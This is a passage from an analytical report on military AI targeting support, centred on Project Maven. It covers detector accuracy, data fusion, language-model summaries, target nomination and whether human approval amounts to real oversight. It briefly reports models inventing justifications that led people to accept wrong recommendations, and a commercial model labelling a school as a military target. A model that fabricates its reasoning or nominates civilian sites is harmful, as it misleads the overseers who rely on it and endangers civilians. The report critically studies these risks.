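Newer scores are hard to find. In May 2025 Whitworth told an industry conference that the best measure of the year was how quickly the models ran, and that their delay had improved by 80 percent since Maven became a programme of record. Speed doesn't measure accuracy, since a faster detector also produces its wrong alerts sooner. NGA's AI page lists making models "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figures.

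NGA has begun checking models more formally. In August 2024 it announced a pilot program to set a government standard for assessing the robustness and reliability of computer vision models, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of which Maven was using. Accreditation is some evidence that a model met the agency's criteria, but outsiders would need the test conditions and error rates to judge how it might perform in snow.

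Companies say they can keep up with changing conditions by retraining models quickly. Striveworks (2026), which sells software for this purpose, claims that its models stayed accurate on several Navy vessels as conditions at sea changed, and that retraining took hours. Its announcement includes no accuracy figures. Whitworth similarly claimed that an NGA system lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. Fast retraining would be valuable, but someone must first notice that the old model has got worse and then label examples from the new conditions.

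### When the right answer arrives late or never

A deployed detector is difficult to check because it rarely comes with ground truth, the correct answers to compare with its output. Staff running a test know where the launchers are, but in a war the answer might come days later from another satellite pass, months later from captured equipment, or not at all. By the time an answer arrives, the weather may have changed or the suppliers may have replaced the model.

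Analysts can judge the alerts, but they don't see what the software has missed. Suppose snow lowers sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent and leaves the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. The number of missed launchers rises from five to 20, but the number of alerts falls only from about 145 to about 130, which could easily mean that a few launchers had moved away. Knowing the precision wouldn't tell analysts how many launchers were missed either. In the table, precision is 9 percent for both the low threshold and the snow, but the software misses one launcher with the low threshold and 20 in the snow.

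A unit could check some of the tiles that raised no alert. At the middle threshold in clear weather, there would be about 9,855 such tiles, five of which would contain a launcher. An analyst who examined 500 of them at random and made no mistakes would have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one launcher. With the snow figures from the table, the chance would be about 65 percent. So finding no launchers, or only one, would not show whether the detector was working well.

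The analyst's judgement of an alert is also an imperfect substitute for ground truth, because it often relies on the same picture the software used. A decoy that fools the software may fool her too. If she accepts it, it will be recorded as a correct detection and may go into the next training set labelled "launcher". The share of alerts that analysts accept therefore measures how often they agree with the software, which equals accuracy only when the analysts are right. Checking against other sources would help, but Manson argues that the pace of American operations is eroding the ability to do so, according to GZERO Media (2026).

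Whether a detection was a real threat can stay in dispute for years. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the raid that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

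A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success because there was a vehicle on the road. But a correct "vehicle" label doesn't show whether the men inside were fighters, which was what mattered. Developers also can't easily use the case to test software meant to tell fighters from civilians, because the military and the survivor disagree about the right label.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers working with the 18th Airborne Corps's version of Maven noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and helped the developers improve it across different conditions. The corps developed and tested the software in 90-day cycles, timed to regular exercises that built up to live fire at practice targets.

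Misses are easier to count in exercises because the staff know where they put the targets. On operations, a force could park a few of its own vehicles in the search area and check how many the detector finds. When snow arrives, this could give an early warning that the detector is missing vehicles, provided the parked ones look enough like the enemy's.

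## How detections become the commander's picture

Commanders seldom look at a detector's alerts. They usually see a map or a few lines of text that staff and software have put together from many reports, such as a box around an object in drone video, a radar track, an intercepted radio call and a message from a patrol. Data fusion combines these reports into one account of what is where. It can correct a single sensor's mistakes, but it can also make weak evidence look strong.

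### Matching reports to one vehicle

In this invented example, the drone's camera finds a vehicle on the hill track at 14:20, heading east at 28 kilometres an hour. At 14:23 a radar aircraft reports a moving vehicle farther along the track. The fusion software first has to work out whether this is one vehicle or two. It predicts that the first vehicle would have moved 1.4 kilometres east in those three minutes, and finds that the radar report is 150 metres from that point.

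The software then compares this gap with the expected error. If the prediction is typically wrong by 120 metres and the radar by 50, the typical gap between them is √(120² + 50²) = 130 metres. A gap of 150 metres is close to this, so the software treats both reports as the same vehicle. If the gap were 600 metres, the software would start a second track, which is a running record of one object's position and movement.

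Next, the software updates the vehicle's position by averaging the prediction and the radar report, with more weight on the more precise one. The radar report gets 120² ÷ (120² + 50²), or 85 percent, of the weight. The new position has a typical error of about 46 metres, slightly less than the radar's 50, and becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

Matching is hardest when vehicles travel close together. If the software merges two launchers into one track, one of them disappears from the map. If it splits one launcher into two tracks, the commander may send a drone to look for a launcher that doesn't exist. Tracks also go stale. A vehicle that drives under trees at 30 kilometres an hour could be five kilometres away after ten minutes, while its symbol stays where a sensor last detected it.

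Fusion can also connect records that nobody had compared. In 2011 Drew Cukor, who later ran Project Maven, helped American forces in Afghanistan start using Palantir's data software. By combining sources, the software showed that the forces had raided the same location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare.

### When two reports share a source

Fusion software also combines evidence about what an object is. One method starts with the odds that the vehicle is a launcher and multiplies them by the weight of each report:

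odds after the reports = odds before × weight of first report × weight of second report

A report's weight is how many times more likely that report would be if the vehicle were a launcher than if it were an ordinary lorry. Suppose one in five heavy vehicles in these hills is a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The drone's detector labels the vehicle a launcher. This report has a weight of 4, so the odds become even, or a probability of 50 percent. Then a radio receiver on another aircraft picks up a signal from the same spot that is typical of a launcher. This report also has a weight of 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. This calculation is sound as long as the camera and the receiver make their mistakes independently.

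Now suppose there was no radio signal. Instead, an intelligence cell watched the same drone video and reported a launcher near a shed, without mentioning the video. The software treats the report as a second source and raises the probability to 80 percent, when it should still be about 50 percent. If an allied headquarters then rewords the report and passes it on, the software could count the video a third time and raise the probability to 94 percent.

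The intelligence cell's judgement might help confirm a detection, since a careful analyst can catch a detector's mistake. But it adds much less than a separate sensor would, because the analyst relies on the same image as the detector. A decoy that fools one camera could also fool a second, so a radio receiver gives better confirmation, unless the enemy has fitted the decoy with a transmitter.

The obvious remedy is for every report to name the original sensor and the time of the recording, so that the software counts each recording once. Johnson's design for the naval drone similarly labelled each fact with the sensor it came from. Text is harder to trace, because people paraphrase earlier reports and sometimes omit a source to protect it.

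Sheer volume can have a similar effect. Probasco, Toner and colleagues warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 CSET report, that some platforms may flood the data stream with a single sensor's output, so that people and computers rely on it too heavily. Hughes, Carter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a 2024 report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. In this loop, a biased model influences what data gets collected, then becomes more confident in its predictions on the new data. In the hills, a detector that wrongly favours sheds would keep sending the drone back to sheds, and each new alert would seem to confirm the last.

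### Summaries written by language models

A language model can read more reports than any staff officer and summarize them in a paragraph. It might receive one report of a "possible launcher, low confidence" and two messages that repeat it, and write that multiple sources report a launcher. That summary would omit the low confidence and treat the repeated messages as independent sources.

Two American officers used language models during exercises to search open sources and prepare intelligence reports, according to an MIT Technology Review account cited in IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*. Officials and analysts whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed in Britain thought accurate summaries of many sources would be useful, but the models would need to cite their sources accurately so that analysts could check them.

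A citation helps only if the reader has the time and knowledge to follow it. Probasco, Toner and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to give a senior commander a summary tool meant for trained intelligence officers, because the commander may lack the background to notice a missing indicator or an invented fact. They also cite research in which models made up justifications for their recommendations, which made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Asking a model to explain its output is therefore a poor substitute for reading the original report.

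### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system that does all of this is the American Maven Smart System, a software platform where users see detections alongside other information. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the platform from the wider Maven programme, which began with drone video in 2017 and also includes the detectors. Google was an early partner in the programme but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

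The 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with the platform in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the platform had become central to the corps's targeting work.

Its main attraction was that it put separate sources in one place. Analysts had previously moved between disconnected systems, and some compared printouts from terminals in different locations. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson's book. These sources can include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents.

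Users see detections on a shared map. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A user can check the detectors' labels, task other detectors, and open the underlying feed without changing systems. The same screen can also suggest weapons for a target and relay an order to strike.

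Palantir later added language models. Its unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes one tool for analysing uploaded documents, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He also said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, a much harder task in which wrong answers are difficult to recognise.

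Anthropic's model Claude powered these tools at first. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute over restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop then reported that the department was set to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. A replacement will probably make different mistakes, so analysts who have learned where the old summaries go wrong may have to learn the new model's errors.

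The platform has spread well beyond intelligence staff. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the platform become a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, and moved its oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. In September Cameron Stanley, who heads that office, said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems and was expanding into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

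*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Marines now also file their situation reports through it. Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so users depend on software to choose what they see.

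The published claims about the system's benefits come from people with very different positions and evidence:

| Claim | Who makes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | CSET researchers, working with a Johns Hopkins laboratory | Exercises, compared with a wartime staff from 2003 |
| Staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data | Cukor, Maven's founding director | A remark in an interview |
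| Language models increase targeting speed fivefold | An anonymous NGA official | An interview with Manson |
| The number of users doubles every six months | Palantir | The company's own claim |

The exercise result is the strongest of these because outside researchers studied the work, although an exercise is easier to run than a war. The claim about users is weaker. CSIS combined it with the 20,000 users NGA announced in May 2025 to estimate that there were by then roughly 80,000, but nobody has published a count that confirms this.

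Some figures also change as people repeat them. In May 2025 Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir’s AI software*. Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, later reported this goal as a capability, attributing to him the claim that Maven can generate a thousand targeting recommendations an hour. Neither figure measures how many good decisions a staff has made in an hour.

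More importantly, none of these figures measures the map's accuracy. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and points out that people can validate the labels. But they may not have had time to do so. To test the conclusion, researchers would have to count how many symbols on the map are duplicates, out of date or wrong, and compare the result with the older way of working.

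The map can also show only what units feed into it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined two other tasks that such software could support, ammunition resupply and planning air sorties. In both, the main obstacle was getting access to data that units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets. A commander may therefore have a detailed picture of enemy vehicles but poor information about friendly ammunition.

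### Systems outside the United States

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Ukraine's Delta system with Maven because both gather intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets.

According to a Reuters report that IDSA cites, six researchers in China used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool designed to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Some of the researchers were from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. Their account is evidence that Chinese military researchers are trying to build such tools, but not that any commander uses ChatBIT.

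### How doubt disappears on the way up

Decision-makers were receiving intelligence without its caveats long before AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the evidence behind them. AI adds another kind of uncertainty at the start of the chain, and people often express it as a number that looks more exact than it is.

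Suppose the detector gives the vehicle in the hills a score of 0.83. The analyst knows from experience that about 70 percent of alerts with such scores have been correct in this terrain, so she writes that it is "likely" a launcher. A scale for analysts, on slides hosted by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. If she had treated the score as an 83 percent probability, she would have written "very likely".

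She adds that the vehicle is likely still in the shed where the drone last detected it, again meaning about 70 percent. Each statement sounds fairly confident, but if the two doubts are independent, the chance that there is a launcher in the shed is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The map may nevertheless show a launcher symbol on the shed, and the evening summary may read "one launcher, northern valley".

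A map could preserve more of this doubt by showing a broken outline for an unconfirmed identity, a circle that grows with the time since the last sighting, and the number of independent sources. Such displays may or may not lead people to rely on the system more sensibly.

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the uncertainty in stages. The analyst would first receive detailed information about the model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. This would be condensed into two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help the analyst choose the wording of the final assessment.

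This would suit busy readers, but one rating for a whole model can mislead. The low-threshold detector in the earlier table missed almost no launchers, but most of its alerts were false. A commander should be very doubtful when it reports a launcher and much less so when it reports none. The rating would need to describe the particular statement the commander is reading, not just the model that produced it.

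The Turing researchers ran a tabletop exercise with 16 British officials to see how senior people respond to such intelligence. The officials received results from a fictitious AI system in a scenario about election security. They scrutinised this intelligence much more than usual, and all of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret. They wanted confirmation from other kinds of source, and were more willing to believe that AI had identified an event than that it had worked out the cause. They considered its output useful for starting an investigation but not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

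Technical detail did not help everyone. Officials who understood AI led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn’t feel confident enough to make a decision." The researchers therefore recommend a plain assessment for all readers, with technical details available on request and a short expert briefing before important decisions. They also want formal accreditation for AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

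The exercise was small, and the officials knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. The study also excluded operational and tactical decisions. An official who can ask for an expert has a very different job from a commander with troops in range of a launcher, so commanders may not be as cautious.

Interviewees generally thought that a final report need only mention that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the model's errors. But if software wrote an intelligence product and sent it directly to a commander, no analyst would have judged those errors first, and the commander could not tell from an "AI" label how large they were.

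### Limits and safeguards for commanders

The CSET report addresses commanders at the operational level, who coordinate several units, their supplies and their fire. Probasco and colleagues group the limits of decision support systems under scope, data and how people use the systems.

Scope is the range of questions the software can reasonably answer. A system can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys well-understood physical laws, but it has no comparable laws for predicting what an enemy commander will do. More data may reduce the uncertainty, but some will always remain, just as seeing a thousand flips of a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict the next one. General-purpose chatbots make it harder to stay within scope because they will attempt almost any question, including ones that nobody has tested them on.

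The data can also be incomplete or wrong. Friendly units with poor radios may report their positions late or inaccurately, and some enemies are good at hiding or planting false information. According to the report, traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable when there are few training examples, because analysts can draw on a wider understanding of the situation.

People using the system may defer to it or notice mainly what supports their existing view. Organisations may respond to faster software by expecting quicker decisions and cutting the staff who would have caught its mistakes. This is a particular concern when a system's main selling point is that 20 people can do the work of 2,000.

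The report recommends five safeguards:

- Commanders should decide when, where and for what purpose a unit may use the system, and withdraw permission if conditions change.
- Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
- Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance data with specialists who test the system.
- Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI, much as units already have safety programmes.
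- That officer should record the system's faults and users' mistakes.

These proposals are sensible and modelled on existing military practice. The paper compares the first to the rules for the U.S. Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that crews set to fire autonomously only under strict conditions. It doesn't test whether the safeguards would reduce errors with a map or a summary, where it is harder to tell when somebody has gone beyond the permitted use.

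The third and fifth safeguards would at least produce evidence. If a unit recorded each time two symbols turned out to be one vehicle, or a summary dropped a "possible", it would gradually learn how much to trust its map. The Marine Corps has so far proceeded in a different order. According to Terrill, it opened Maven to all its commands, put training materials on a secure website and encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead the rollout, with an implementation plan to follow separately.

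## When informing a commander becomes choosing a target

The software that marks a launcher on the commander's map can also rank it against other targets and match it to a unit that could strike it. Information becomes a target over several such steps, and at each one the software determines part of the decision before a person sees the output.

### One vehicle, four outputs

The analyst first sees the vehicle on the hill track as a box on her screen that means "object here". She decides whether to look closer and whether to ask for another drone. A mistaken box wastes a few seconds of her time. The detector has already removed objects that scored below its threshold, so she can't decide anything about those.

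The software then labels the vehicle "probably a launcher". She can reject the label, ask for a radio or infrared check, or leave the question open. But the software can only assign types its developers trained it to recognise. If those types include launchers and lorries but not milk tankers, it will give a milk tanker the wrong label or none. The label also gives her something to confirm, which is a different task from working out what the vehicle is.

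Next, the vehicle appears on a list as "first of forty by priority". The entries are still cues if the list ranks places to point a camera, but they are target nominations if it ranks objects to attack. Staff decide whether to accept the order and how far down to read, but someone has already decided what counts as important.

The software might score each target by multiplying the probability that its label is correct by a value for that type of target. If there is a 49 percent chance that a launcher is in the shed, and launchers have a value of 10, the shed scores 4.9. A radar truck identified with 90 percent certainty, with a value of 5, scores 4.5. The shed ranks first, even though there is a 51 percent chance that it contains no launcher. If launchers had a value of 9, the shed would score 4.4 and the radar truck would rank first. The commander may never have seen the value assigned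 to launchers. If staff have time to examine only ten of forty entries, the ranking also determines which thirty nobody examines.

Finally, the software compares the units in range, rules out all but one rocket battery and recommends that the battery attack. It may attach an estimate of the harm to civilians, which RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists among the targeting tasks that AI tools can assist or perform. The commander can approve, refuse, choose another weapon or ask for more evidence. But the software has narrowed the question from what to do about the vehicle to whether and how to attack it. The commander can still move the troops, keep watching or wait, as when the vehicle was only an object being tracked, but a recommendation to attack does not list those options unless somebody designed it to.

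By this point the software has nominated a target. An officer still chooses the target if she has the time and means to examine the evidence and reach a different answer. Otherwise the software has in effect chosen it, even though she gives the order.

### Analysis, nomination and weapons

Wood and colleagues want people to stop using the word "AI" in these debates because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. They divide military systems by function and find different problems in each group.

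Software for processing intelligence mostly takes over reading, watching and listening. Primer, for example, sells a tool that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. The tool could mistake a harmless local expression for a suspicious one. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its facial recognition software, which has the more familiar problems of bias and false matches. In both cases an analyst hands over some intellectual work, but people can still judge whom to attack.

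A system that nominates targets can displace the commander's judgment instead of informing it. Israel's Lavender system gives people a risk score based on their calls, messages, social media connections and changes of address, then flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike. Wood and colleagues worry that such systems let people offload decisions about who might live or die, and that the way a recommendation is presented can predispose an officer to accept it. They acknowledge that an intelligence tool and a nomination tool can make the same mistake, but people use the output differently.

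For a weapon that completes an attack after losing its radio link, they expect the main concerns to be reliability and predictability. They think offloading is less of a problem here, which is reasonable for the final approval because no person gives one. But a person must still decide to launch the weapon, and could rely too much on software when making that decision.

The categories fit functions better than products. The paper places Palantir's MetaConstellation platform under intelligence processing, yet notes that its recommendations could contribute to strikes. Maven also performs several functions, so a report that it "supported" a strike could mean that Maven drew the map, detected the vehicle or proposed the attack. Such a report would be more informative if it named the output and the person who acted on it.

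### Whether approval is a real decision

American commanders usually defend these systems by saying that humans have the final authority. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking targets, from AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls leaving much of the information his forces collected "on the floor" because there were too few analysts. Both men spoke to Task & Purpose for *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. In their view, software searches the information so that people have more time for legal and military judgement.

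Some people who work to protect civilians also see potential benefits. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, as long as humans remain accountable, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Human analysts make fatal mistakes. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an American task force watching live video of a pickup truck in Somalia on 1 April 2018. Its members recorded when each adult male got in or out, but mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for a man. The strike killed them both. Software might have caught the error if developers had built and tested it to recognise children.

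Critics accept that a person formally approves each strike, but doubt that the person always gives it much thought. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, fears approval could become "a mere formality". Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports a similar warning from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, that commanders may become too willing to defer to algorithms.

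Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from stamping his approval. At one stage, Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, which one officer could approve in about 26 eight-hour days at that rate. This is one person's account of one system, so it shows that approval can become a formality but not how often it does.

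The disagreement depends partly on how an armed force uses the time it saves:

minutes per nomination = number of reviewers × 60 ÷ nominations per hour

Five reviewers who share ten target nominations an hour have 30 minutes for each. If software raises the number to 100, they have three minutes. AI gives officers more time to think about each target only if their superiors don't use all the time it saves to attack more targets.

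Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, describes the gain mainly as productivity. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he claims that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan attacks on about a thousand targets for the second Gulf War, whereas one person did the equivalent work for about two thousand targets in Iran in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Other people may have reviewed the plans afterwards, and Sankar has an interest in making the saving sound large.

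There must also be people available to use the time. The Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine before the Iran war, and Central Command's own team for preventing civilian harm has one person left, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. A defence official told reporters that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. The article supports its headline's claim of a swap with staff cuts and an official's praise for Maven, which is weaker evidence than a record of Maven doing the staff's work would be.

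### The 2026 war against Iran

American officials have been unusually open about using AI in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift through data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military attack 2,000 separate targets in four days, using slightly more than one munition for each. On 8 April the White House reported a total of more than 13,000 targets for the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters.

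According to Klare, commanders could ask the system for lists of particular kinds of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. These functions go well beyond informing commanders and amount to nominating targets, although officials have not shown how many of the 13,000 targets came from such lists.

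Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Officers may have had longer than that to review each one, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets before the war. If each target took two hours of an officer's time, 42 officers on duty at all times could have reviewed them all. The number of reviewers and the time they had would be much better evidence of oversight than the number of strikes, but RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

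The worst known error happened on the first day, when an American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. He writes that the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. RUSI also blames people for relying on old data, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped track the target, model the strike or choose the weapon.

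These explanations are compatible. One person could fail to update a map, software could carry the old entry onto a list, and another person could approve it without looking at a recent image. That would be human error, but the speed of the process might also have weakened the final check. Democracy Now! reported that by late March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part. Bloomberg later reported that outdated intelligence and too much reliance on Maven had both contributed, according to *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news article from Albeu.

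Albeu also describes a test in which the research institute Vals AI showed commercial models satellite images of the school from 2024 and 2025, including one that showed children in a playground. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of the standard trials. The test didn't use Maven, so it can't explain the strike, but it suggests that newer images may not be enough to stop a model from nominating a school as a target.

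The military may be unable to say afterwards which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said her command had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", which sounds more like cueing than nomination. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later acknowledged killing him unintentionally. A spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played a part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether his death resulted from one of the strikes Moore had described.

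The newsletter writer theiceman reports in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* that Southern Command, citing operational security, declined to say whether it used AI in its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Eastern Pacific. Secrecy might be justified during an operation, but if a command keeps no record of where AI contributed, it can't measure, even internally, how often AI led to a wrongful attack.

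### Early Maven use in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, published in November 2026, tried to look for such effects from outside. Katrina Manson had reported that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the third row and the last column of this table follow by arithmetic:

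| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Airwars compiles its records from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents, according to The Intercept (2020). American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167. The official count is too small for a useful comparison, so researchers must rely on outside records, even though local reporting may have become more or less thorough over the four years.

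Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. Maven might have increased strikes by finding more targets, which was one of its aims. But the Trump administration had also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Shabibi's article acknowledges all these changes.

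The timing suggests that the new rules drove the increase. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reports that 33 of the first 35 strikes in Somalia under President Trump came after the start of July 2017, so the increase began about five months before Maven arrived. Strikes were then running at roughly 65 a year, whereas Amnesty International counted at least 47 in all of 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The two groups may count strikes differently, but these figures show no sudden jump when Maven was introduced. In Yemen, American forces carried out 30 strikes within a month of news of a similar declaration, nearly as many as in all of 2016. Maven had not yet reached any battlefield, so looser rules could evidently bring a rapid increase without it.

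The higher share of strikes that harmed civilians is harder to explain by the number of strikes. That share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance roughly one time in four. Looser rules could also have raised the risk. The 2018 pickup strike came after Maven's arrival, and The Intercept's account of the Pentagon inquiry attributes it to people misreading video under those rules.

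Developers had trained the early models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Shabibi does not claim that the models' poor accuracy in unfamiliar terrain applies there, so the low figures don't settle the question either.

The comparison therefore can't show whether Maven added to the deaths, reduced them, or had no effect. Shabibi's narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is well supported by the public record, and it matters because advocates often promise both. To find out what effect Maven had, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and for what, then compare them with other strikes in the same months under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses how Maven was used in individual strikes.

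A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterring war and protecting civilians when war happens. As Bot Mutiny reports it, the reply does not address the Somalia figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### Signs that a system still only informs

An inspector could learn a lot from a unit's records about whether its officers still choose the targets, without deciding whether the software counts as "AI".

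The records should show how long each review took, and the inspector could compare this with the time a proper check needs. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to watch the original video, find the latest image of the site and check the list of protected places. If reviewers approve nominations after an average of three minutes, they must be skipping some of this work.

The rate at which reviewers reject nominations is useful only alongside an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Reviewers who reject two nominations in 100 may be doing well if the software is nearly always right. If 30 of the 100 are wrong, they are approving at least 28 wrong nominations. Reviewers should also reject more when the software becomes less accurate, for example after snowfall. In an exercise, staff could insert nominations they know to be false and count how many the reviewers catch.

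Reviewers also need to see the evidence behind a recommendation. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues that commanders should be able to see the intelligence behind a strike so they can question the identification themselves, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. They would need the original image or recording and its date, because the software can label a target very confidently from an old map. A summary by the same software would not be an independent check.

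What the software filtered out is harder to inspect than what it displays. A reviewer should be able to open the detections below the threshold, the lower-ranked entries and the options the software did not recommend. The display should also show which civilian objects the software can recognise and when a sensor last scanned for them. A detector trained only on military equipment will leave a school playground unmarked, so the playground will look the same as empty ground on the map.

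## How operators gain and lose trust through use

An analyst who has used the launcher-detection software for a year will probably treat its alerts differently from a new analyst. She may remember a night when it found a launcher she had overlooked, or a week when it kept marking haystacks as launchers. These memories affect how carefully she checks the next alert, as does the attitude to machines she brought to the job.

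The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a framework, proposed by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir in 2015, that separates the influences on trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy or tired the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, at first from its reputation and later from using it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues likewise argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that trust in AI varies across systems, people and contexts. Asking soldiers whether they trust AI in general would therefore reveal little about how they would treat a particular detector.

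### Before the first alert

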